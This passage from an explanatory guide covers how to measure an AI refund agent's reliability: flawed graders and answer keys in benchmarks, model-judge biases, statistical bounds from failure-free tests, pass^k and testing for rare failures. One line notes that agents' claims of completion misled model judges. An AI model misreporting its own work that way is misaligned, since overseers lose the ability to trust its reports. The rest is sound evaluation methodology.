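*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited graders of this kind in three benchmarks of simulated robots. In one task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The grader checks that the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that the gripper has received a command to open. It passed a robot that was still holding the object 21 cm above the stand. In another task, a robot picked up two bottles as instructed, but the grader failed it because the bottles weren't at the centre of the table, which the instruction didn't require. Across 142 tasks, the audit found 61 defects, 40 that caused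 false acceptances and 21 that caused false rejections. Repairing the graders and rescoring the same runs changed up to 9.1% of a robot model's results.

An expert's demonstration shows only that a grader accepts one correct way of doing the task. The shop should also test its grader on wrong end states, such as a double refund or a refund to the wrong card, and on unusual but correct ones, such as a refund split across two cards because the customer paid with both.

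### Running automated tests

Tests are the usual way to grade code written by an agent. They run the code on chosen inputs, so they miss any fault that those inputs don't trigger. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, the reference solution still passed the tests after one block of its changes was removed, although some of those blocks may not have mattered much.

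Tests can also require things that aren't in the task description. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the request, so any working solution without a function of that name fails.

A gap in a benchmark's tests affects the score only if agents submit wrong solutions that pass because of it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, in which a model judged agents' solutions to 30 tasks each from DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE's tests accepted wrong solutions only 0.3% of the time, presumably because agents seldom omit the specific part that the tests don't cover. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected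 correct ones 24% of the time.

### Asking specialists

Specialists can judge qualities that tests don't cover, usually with a *rubric*, a written list of what to look for. In March 2026 METR published a study that compared specialists' judgments with test results. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. They came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts had checked.

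The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 tasks, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them. They decided whether they would add each change to the project. If not, they recorded whether it failed to solve the problem, broke other code or fell short on quality, for instance by ignoring the project's standards.

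The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach and divided the merge rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average (with a standard error of 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests.

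Only part of this gap comes from flaws in the tests. They check whether code works, while a maintainer also cares whether other people can read and maintain it. A team that only needs working code would count fewer of the rejected changes as failures. But some changes that passed the tests didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and those are false acceptances even for that team.

METR gives several caveats. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would, so the study doesn't show that they couldn't write mergeable code. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes.

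The 68% shows how much specialists' verdicts can vary. If the human fixes were all acceptable, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of them. Specialists also accept flawed work. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks so that it could remove the flawed ones. At least six engineers later re-examined each of 138 tasks, out of the 500 it kept, that one of its models had often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

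### Using a model as a judge

A model judge reads the agent's output, and sometimes the whole run, and gives a verdict. It costs far less than a specialist and can grade free text, which most programs do badly. In the block-stacking experiment that Samani and Atkeson describe, GPT-4 accepted most of the invalid plans and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones. GPT-4 is old, but newer judges also make many mistakes. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which models looked for failures in robots' work. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right.

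Claims of completion misled the judges that Advani tested, and model judges have other known biases. The owner can test for them by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict:

| The judge may favour | Test |
|---|---|
| Long answers | Add true but irrelevant sentences to a wrong reply |
| A polished or confident style | Rewrite a wrong reply in better prose without changing its facts |
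| The answer in a particular position | Swap the two replies that the judge is comparing |
| Text from its own model | Compare its verdicts on its own model's runs and on other models' runs with those of specialists |

Order bias arises when a judge compares replies, so the shop can avoid it by having the judge grade each run separately. The other biases have less effect if the judge is given the payment record and the correct outcome and only has to check whether the agent's message agrees with them. The program that compares records checks whether the payment itself was right.

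### When the answer key is wrong

A grader that compares work with an expected result will misjudge work if that result is wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key includes a $150 certificate for the customer, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Another key includes a charge for two bags that should be free. Others accept only one outcome where the policy allows several, such as a booking with either no checked bags or three free ones.

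GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks and 78.9% on the corrected version. Correcting the answer keys doesn't account for the whole difference, because Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote vague customer instructions, which they found in 31 of the 50 tasks. Some of their corrections to the keys probably had no effect on scores. Removing a needless flight search, for example, doesn't change the final database.

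OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for features that the task description left out. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Investigator agents supervised by researchers identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

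*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task that any correct solution fails. The agent's code has to report whether a value is absent from a list. For the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, the correct answer is "true", but the test expects "false".

Database benchmarks have similar problems. *SALUS* (2026) found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. Of those 68 errors, 47 remained after BIRD's team reviewed and updated the benchmark in November 2025.

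A faulty answer key doesn't always change the result. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) examined 81 failed data-processing tasks and found that the benchmark caused at least one error in 67 of them. In 55 of those 67, the agent had also made an error. Correcting the benchmark raised the agent's success rate from 22.7% to 32.5%, a large gain but much smaller than you might expect from 67 faulty tasks.

When an agent's answer and the answer key disagree, people often blame the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects in a set of software tasks, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. They suggest investigating the key when several independently generated solutions agree with each other but not with the key. The shop can do this too, but a person has to settle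 each case, because every run may make the same mistake, such as counting the 30 days from the order date. The owner should also recheck some of the runs that passed, because if people correct grading errors only among the failures, the score can only go up.

### How a wrong key makes an agent look overconfident

The perfectly calibrated refund agent always states 95% confidence and handles 95 of every 100 requests correctly. If the answer key is wrong on ten of those 95, the agent scores only 85% and appears overconfident by ten percentage points.

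Rabanser and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench. Calibration improved more noticeably than any of their other reliability measures. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* lists 13 agents scored on all 50 tasks, with an average calibration error of 0.46. In Princeton HAL's corresponding table for the 26 clean tasks, the average is 0.32. The average AUROC barely differs (0.55 and 0.56), so the agents were still poor at telling which tasks they had failed. The clean tasks may also be easier, which would improve the calibration of any agent that is always confident.

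Broken tasks probably explain only part of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, and no solution could pass any of them, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate on the sound tasks would be about 50% instead of 35%, still well below its average estimate of 73%.

### Checking a judge against specialists

The owner can measure a judge's error rates as follows:

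1. Take a random sample of runs and add some known failures.
2. Have two specialists grade each run separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle any disagreements.
3. Calculate the share of correct runs that the judge accepts and, separately, the share of wrong runs that it accepts.
4. If the results lead to a change in the judge's instructions, repeat the measurement on new runs.

The overall rate of agreement with specialists isn't enough to show that a judge is reliable. If an agent is right 97% of the time, a judge that approves everything will agree with the specialists on 97% of the agent's runs. A random sample of 500 runs would contain only about 15 wrong ones, too few to measure well how often the judge approves wrong work, so the owner needs to add failed runs to the sample.

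*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports this kind of check on a grader for scientific computing tasks. The grader accepted three of 800 outputs that the researchers had labelled invalid (0.38%) and rejected six of 400 valid ones (1.5%). In a comparison with human judgments on 200 cases, both error rates were 2.0%. For the shop's check, known failures are best drawn from mistakes that agents have actually made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

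A judge can also hand its doubtful cases to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) give each of a judge's verdicts an uncertainty score and accept only those below a threshold. They count the errors among accepted verdicts on cases with known answers and calculate an upper limit for the judge's true error rate. They then choose the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target. For example, two errors in 400 accepted verdicts give an upper limit of about 1.6% at 95% confidence, which would meet a target of 2% but not 1%. When a verdict is too uncertain to accept, the judge searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if the new verdict is also too uncertain.

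With a target error rate of 20%, one judge could decide about 45% of trivia questions without a search. A team that wants far fewer errors should expect its judge to leave many more cases undecided. Badshah and colleagues warn that trying many thresholds on the same cases weakens the guarantee unless the calculation accounts for this.

### Correcting the score for the grader's errors

An owner who knows how often the grader errs can correct the agent's score. Call the true success rate *t*. The grader accepts a share *a* of correct runs (the true acceptance rate) and a share *f* of wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). The observed pass rate *p* includes both:

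> *p* = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Solving for *t* gives

> true rate = (observed pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose a grader accepts 86% of runs, and is known to accept 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. The true success rate is (0.86 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.88. In 1,000 runs, 880 are correct and the grader accepts 836 of them. It also accepts 24 of the 120 wrong ones, for a total of 860. The observed score is too low because the grader wrongly rejects 44 correct runs and wrongly accepts only 24 incorrect ones.

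The correction works badly if the grader can hardly tell right from wrong. GPT-4 accepted 92 of the 100 block-stacking plans, although only 55 were valid. It accepted 98% of valid plans and 84% of invalid ones, and the difference between those rates, which is the denominator in the formula, is only about 0.14. As a result, raising the observed acceptance rate from 92% to 93% raises the estimated share of valid plans from 55% to 62%. The correction also depends on the grader making errors at the same rates on the test as on the sample used to measure them.

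The grader's own rates are estimates too. Suppose the owner measured them on 200 correct runs, of which the grader accepted 190, and 200 wrong runs, of which it accepted 40. The 95% intervals are 91.0–97.6% for true acceptance and 14.7–26.2% for false acceptance. The table shows how much each could change the corrected score, leaving aside chance in the observed pass rate:

| | Observed 86% | Observed 94.25% |
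|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 88% | 99% |
| Range from uncertainty in true acceptance | 85.1–93.0% | 95.7% to over 100% |
| Range from uncertainty in false acceptance | 86.9–88.8% | 98.9–99.1% |

A result over 100% means only that the data don't rule out a perfect agent. The range caused by uncertainty in the true acceptance rate is slightly wider near 99%, and it matters much more there because the shop has only one percentage point to spare. With this grader, the owner can't tell a 99% agent from a 96% one. Most of the uncertainty comes from false rejections, since nearly all the runs are correct. To measure the true acceptance rate to within half a percentage point, the owner would need specialists to identify about 7,300 correct runs.

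It takes much less work to have a person re-examine every run that the grader rejects. In 1,000 runs by an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, this grader would reject about 58, of which about 50 are correct. The person would overturn those rejections and confirm the other eight runs as failures. The grader will also have missed a few failures. If it accepts between 14.7% and 26.2% of wrong runs, the total number of failures is between 9.4 and 10.8, which puts the agent's success rate on these 1,000 runs between 98.9% and 99.1%.

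## How many successful runs are enough

Suppose the owner draws 30 requests at random from the workload and the agent gets all 30 right. An agent that fails one request in 20 on average would also do this about 21% of the time, so the owner has to work out which failure rates 30 successful runs can rule out.

### Tests without a failure

Say the agent fails a share *p* of requests, and each run succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as the failure rate rises. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

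> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
>
> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent succeeds in all 30 runs, its owner can rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, because an agent that failed more often would get through all 30 less than 5% of the time. The agent could still fail 5% of requests.

When *p* is small, it can be estimated in your head as 3/*n*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983. Medical writers had discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators use it for side effects that no trial participant had. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended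 it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, but only for series of more than 30 cases.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three | Errors in 2,000 requests at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 518 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 190 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 99 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 |

After 30 runs without an error, the owner still can't rule out as many as 190 errors a month. Even if the supplier had drawn the ten requests in its demonstration at random and every refund had been correct, as many as 518 errors a month would still be possible. To claim a 99% success rate with 95% confidence, the shop needs 299 runs without an error. Each additional nine in the claimed rate (99.9%, then 99.99%) requires about ten times as many runs.

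The formula applies only to a simple random sample of the workload. If the test has a larger share of disputed requests than the workload does, the owner should calculate a separate bound for each kind of request.

The number of runs needed also depends on how well the grader detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events whenever a study reports none. If a grader misses 20% of failures, 299 clean verdicts only limit the true failure rate to about 1.25%, or 25 errors a month. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 373 clean verdicts.

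Treating the bound as a forecast can mislead the owner. Suppose the shop already has an agent that is known to fail 5% of requests, and a new one has just passed 30 out of 30. Comparing the new agent's 9.5% bound with 5% would favour the old agent. But if the owner considered all failure rates equally likely before the test, the new agent's expected failure rate is now 1/32, or about 3%, and there is an 80% chance that it fails less often than the old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that a 95% bound chosen out of caution can lead to bad decisions when someone uses it in later calculations. It recommends stating what was known beforehand and working with the whole range of plausible rates. That approach works well for choosing between two agents, but the bound is probably still better for holding a supplier to a promised rate, because the supplier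 and the shop don't have to agree on what to believe before the test.

### Tests with some failures

Most tests of any length include a failure. The *exact binomial bound*, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, extends the same reasoning. If the agent failed *k* of *n* runs, the bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

> Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

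Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. Spreadsheets and statistics packages can solve this for *p*. One failure in 299 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, or 32 errors a month. To claim 99% reliability with one failure, the shop needs 473 runs.

The more familiar method estimates the standard error from the observed failure rate *q*, as √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), and adds a margin of about two standard errors. When there are no failures, this margin is zero, as if the agent were certain to be perfect. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact bound, which holds for any number of independent runs, to test control software that a vendor delivers without revealing how it works. The familiar method is unreliable whenever the failure rate is near 0% or 100%.

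A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it rejects many good agents. The table shows four ways to establish 99% reliability, and how often an agent more reliable than that would pass each one.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 99.5% agent passes | Chance that a 99.9% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
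| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

An agent that fails one request in 1,000 fails a tenth as often as the shop allows, but it would still fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time. If test cases are inexpensive, the owner should choose a longer test. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time will often fail whichever test the owner chooses, because there are too few runs to distinguish 99.5% from 99% reliably.

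### Deciding when to stop

These figures hold only if the owner fixes the number of runs beforehand and counts every run. Suppose a supplier advertises 30 successes in a row. An agent that fails one request in ten has a 4% chance of getting a given set of 30 requests right, but over 300 runs it has about a 75% chance of producing a streak of 30 somewhere. A supplier who keeps testing until the streak appears will need 226 runs on average.

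An honest owner can make a milder version of the same mistake. The owner plans 299 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 473. The owner extends it again to 628 after a second failure and to 773 after a third. Each test would be sound on its own, but the agent has four chances to pass. An agent that fails exactly 1% of requests would pass one of them about 11% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

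The owner should therefore choose one row of the table in advance. *Sample size required for no failures*, part of the documentation for a Python library for reliability engineers, describes two options if a failure occurs in a test planned for none. The tester can complete the planned runs and report the bound the results support, or switch to a sequential plan, which has limits for accepting and rejecting at every stage. The owner should choose such a plan before the first run. The owner should also set the rule for discarding runs by then, for example when the simulated payment service crashes. Otherwise, the owner may be tempted to look for technical faults only in the runs that failed.

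After repairing an agent, its owner can't simply count the old version's successes toward the new one. Suppose the agent fails on run 250, the owner rewrites a prompt, and the next 49 runs are clean. Those 49 runs give an upper bound of 5.9% on the new version's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one.

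According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), drug regulators initially treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, trials had to be large enough for the claim they were meant to support, and researchers had to register their plans beforehand.

### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

Running 30 requests ten times each is easier than preparing 300 different ones, but the repeats show how the agent handles those 30 requests and little about any others. If the agent misunderstands the rule for gift cards, for example, it will probably fail all ten runs of a gift-card request for the same reason.

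Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, published by Microsoft in November, separate the two kinds of chance involved. Each task has its own success probability for a given agent. If the owner runs *M* tasks *N* times each, the average success rate has this variance:

> variance = *V*/*M* + *W*/(*M* × *N*)

*V* is the variance of the success probability across tasks. *W* is the variance of a single run within a task, averaged over tasks. For a task with success probability *s*, the variance of a single run is *s*(1 − *s*). More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

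The share *V*/(*V* + *W*) is the within-task correlation, *r*. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails. Rewriting the variance in terms of *r* gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average:

> effective sample size = *M* × *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

With 30 tasks, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the effective sample size is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. Running each task 100 times would raise it only to about 59, and no number of repeats could raise it above 60. Running 300 different tasks once each would give an effective sample size of 300.

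So if all 300 repeated runs succeed, the owner can't claim a bound of 1%. Treating them as 55 independent runs gives a bound of about 5.3%, or up to 107 errors a month. This figure is still rough, because a test without failures gives no information about the correlation. A cautious owner would count only the 30 tasks and accept the bound of 9.5%.

Variants of a request can cluster in the same way. If someone makes 300 test cases by changing the names and prices in 30 real tickets, the amount of evidence those cases provide may be much closer to that of 30 independent cases than 300.

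Milletarì and Kundu show the size of the error in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct calculation gave 7.3, almost three times as much. The incorrect figure kept shrinking with more runs per task, even though there were still only 20 tasks.

This matters to the shop because it wants to know how the agent will handle next month's requests, most of which will be new. Someone who only wants the agent's average on those 20 tasks can measure it as precisely as they like by repeating them.

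The same reasoning applies to scenarios, Milletarì and Kundu's term for sets of tools and records, such as one company's systems. ThinkingBox, the Microsoft benchmark of office work, has about 100 tasks in each of five fictional companies. Those companies are only five data points for estimating how an agent would do at companies in general, however many tasks each contains. This is a problem for a supplier that sells the agent to hundreds of shops, but not for a shop that uses it in one system.

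The method assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the workload and that runs of the same task don't affect each other. More runs can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. The method is also of little use when an agent never fails in the test, because the estimated standard error is then zero. In that case, the owner should use the exact bound, with one run per task.

### pass@k and pass^k

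An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always fails the same tasks. The owner can find out by running each task several times and comparing pass@k (at least one of *k* runs succeeds) with pass^k (all of them do). Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024, because a customer service agent has to get the same kind of request right every time.

If a task's success probability is *s*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* and pass^k is *s*^*k*. The owner doesn't know *s* and has to estimate both from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded:

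> pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
>
> pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every run succeeded. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose the agent succeeds in eight of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Every group of five contains at least one success, because there were only two failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

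Estimating pass^5 as 0.8^5, or 33%, counts groups in which the same run appears more than once, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method gives results that are too high on average. The formula with combinations is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off. Nine successes in ten runs would give 50%, and ten would give 100%. If the true success probability is 80%, the estimates would average 33% over many repetitions, with a standard error of 29 percentage points for a single task, compared with 13 for the ordinary success rate. An owner therefore needs many tasks to measure pass^k well.

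### Two agents that both average 80%

An erratic refund agent might succeed 80% of the time on every task, while a consistent one might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Both would make about 400 errors in 2,000 requests.

| | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a single run | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Effective sample size of 30 tasks run 10 times each | 300 | 30 |

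The owner of the erratic agent can fix most errors by retrying, if something can detect them. Suppose the agent first works in a copy of the database, a program checks the result against the policy, and the agent starts over after a failure. It fails twice in a row on 4% of requests and three times on 0.8%, so two retries raise the success rate to 99.2%. Without such a check, the owner doesn't know when to retry. Sending difficult requests to a person wouldn't help either, because all requests are equally difficult for this agent.

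Retries don't help with the consistent agent. But one run of each test case is enough to identify the cases it can't do, and the owner can look for what they have in common. If they all involve gift cards, the scaffold can send gift-card requests to an employee, or the owner can correct the instruction that the agent misinterprets. Sending the requests to an employee still leaves that person with 400 a month. If the failed cases have nothing recognisable in common, this owner is worse off than the owner of the inconsistent agent.

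The 33% and 80% are the chances that five runs of the same task all succeed. With five different customers chosen at random, either agent has a 33% chance of giving all of them the right refund. The consistent agent therefore makes no fewer errors in a month, and the shop should still use the single-run success rate to check whether an agent meets its 99% requirement.

Real agents fall between these two. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the single-run success rate. The erratic agent would score 0.64 on this measure and the consistent agent would score 1.

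Comparing the two measures can also show how a model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu tested a small model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training on work like that in ThinkingBox. Its single-run success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the company. Estimates of pass^k also rose, but pass@5 and pass@20 hardly changed, and those differences weren't statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes, and taught it few new ones.

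The model also got worse at some tasks even where its average improved. On the bank's IT desk, where it improved most, its success rate rose on 69 of 104 tasks and fell on 28. Some of those changes are due to chance, since only 46 of them were statistically significant. An owner who replaces one version of an agent with another should run both on the same tasks and check where the new version does worse, even if the average has improved.

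### Very rare failures

Some errors must be much rarer than one in 100. Suppose the shop wants no more than one refund in 100,000 to go to a stranger. To show this at 95% confidence, it needs about 300,000 runs without this error, more than 12 years' worth of requests.

Small tests provide almost no evidence about very low failure rates. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts meant to show whether a model's rate of harmful output has been halved. If the rate is either 0.5% or 1%, a test with no harmful outputs favours the lower rate by almost 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. If the rate is either 0.05% or 0.1%, the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. A single harmful output would then be slightly stronger evidence in the other direction, favouring the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

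Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a common requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

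Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether engineers could meet the reliability requirement faster by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. They saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. Testing finds the frequent faults early, and each remaining fault is harder to find and improves reliability less when fixed.

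Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, to someone with no other information, a system that has run for any period without failing has only an even chance of running equally long again before it fails. A refund agent that has just completed 300 runs without a failure would have about an even chance of completing the next 300. Other evidence, such as a developer's good record with similar products, can justify somewhat more confidence, but in their analysis it is far from enough to support a claim of reliability several orders of magnitude higher.

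Butler and Finelli allow one exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly, because these may get through enough tests. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing the one-in-a-billion requirement takes about 16 months. They caution that systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right.

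A refund agent is closer to this exception than a flight computer is. The shop gets a request roughly every 22 minutes and could run thousands of tests in parallel. Finding 300,000 different requests and deciding the correct outcome of each would be much harder. Littlewood and Strigini revisit their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011). They observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt is now about the test equipment and whatever judges the answers. If the shop's answer key were wrong on one case in 1,000, it would contain 300 errors, while an agent that met the requirement would make about three. They also point out that, contrary to a common misreading, they never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner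 can afford.

### Looking for failures where they cluster

A tester can sometimes use fewer runs by finding out which inputs cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (five nines means 99.999%). Each problem was a template whose names and numbers could be changed to make about 100,000 versions. The failures clustered around particular values. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Another model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

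Their method exploits this pattern:

1. Fill the blanks at random, run the model and note which values appear in the failures.
2. Draw those values more often in the next round, and repeat for ten rounds.
3. Mix in some of the original random sampling, so that every version can still occur.
4. Weight each failure by how likely that version was under the original sampling, divided by how likely it is under the new one.

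The weights undo the oversampling, as in a stratified test, except that here a program finds the cases to oversample. Suppose gift cards make up 1% of refund requests and the owner raises their share of a 1,000-run test to 50%. Each gift-card failure then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a failure. If the agent fails 50 of the 500 gift-card requests and none of the other 500, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%.

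The main danger is missing a second cluster of failures among the requests that the test now draws less often. In this example, the 500 clean runs on other requests only put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate for those requests, so the owner can't yet claim that the overall rate is close to 0.1%.

In the best case, Kim and colleagues reached the same precision as random sampling with 156 times fewer samples. No other combination of model and template gained more than 17-fold, and several gained almost nothing. The estimates still distinguished models that looked equally good. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%.

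The gains depend on several assumptions:

- The tester can describe every input by a known set of values, generate new ones at will and calculate the correct answers.
- The failures are concentrated on a few of those values. If they are spread out, the method does no better than random sampling.
- The model answers each problem several times and the majority answer counts, which removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. The 156-fold gain came from votes of 16 answers. With votes of four, the gain on the same problems was about 1.1.

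Kim and colleagues count each vote as one sample, so a model has to generate many more answers than there are samples. To save computing, they drew the votes from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem. When a model never failed, there was no pattern to use, so they relied on the exact binomial bound instead.

Refund requests fit these assumptions only partly. The owner can systematically vary the payment method, price and delivery date, and a program can calculate the right refund for each combination. But customers' wording is harder to reduce to a list of values, and the shop's agent normally handles each request once, without a vote. The method is probably more useful for finding specific errors, such as mishandled returns on exactly the 30th day, than for proving a failure rate of one in 100,000.

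To guard against payments to strangers, the shop can build the payment tool so that it refunds only the card or account that paid for the order, whatever recipient the agent specifies. The owner then has to check a few lines of ordinary code and the accuracy of the payment records, which is far easier than testing the agent enough to show that it errs less than once in 100,000 requests.

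## Changing the wording, the tools and the conditions

A test with 299 clean runs supports a claim only about the conditions of those runs. Next month a customer may phrase a request in a way that no test case covered, or the supplier of the shop's database may change the date format. *Perturbation testing* is a way to find out in advance how the agent would handle such changes. The tester takes a case with a known correct result, changes something that shouldn't matter, and checks that the agent still gets it right. A good test also changes something that should matter and checks that the agent's decision changes accordingly.

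### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

One real request can supply several tests. Take the customer who returned a $40 kettle that arrived 12 days ago:

| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The customer writes "hiya sent the kettle back, can i get my money pls" instead of a formal request | One refund of $40 |
| The database returns the delivery date before the order date instead of after it | One refund of $40 |
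| The payment tool times out on the first call | One refund of $40 |
| The purchase and delivery dates are 20 days earlier, so the kettle arrived 32 days ago | No refund |

An agent that refunds everyone could pass every test except the last, so the owner should score the original request and the version with earlier dates as a pair. The agent passes only if it refunds the original and refuses the version with earlier dates.

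Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They developed it for programs whose correct output is hard to work out, because a tester may know how two outputs should be related without knowing what either should be. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) adapts it to agents by comparing end states, since two correct runs can use different tools and words.

This method saves the shop work because, once someone has decided that the kettle's owner should get $40, the same answer applies to every rewording. But a person should check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. If one leaves out which of two kettles the customer returned, the agent may be right to ask which one.

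### How the Princeton study measured reliability

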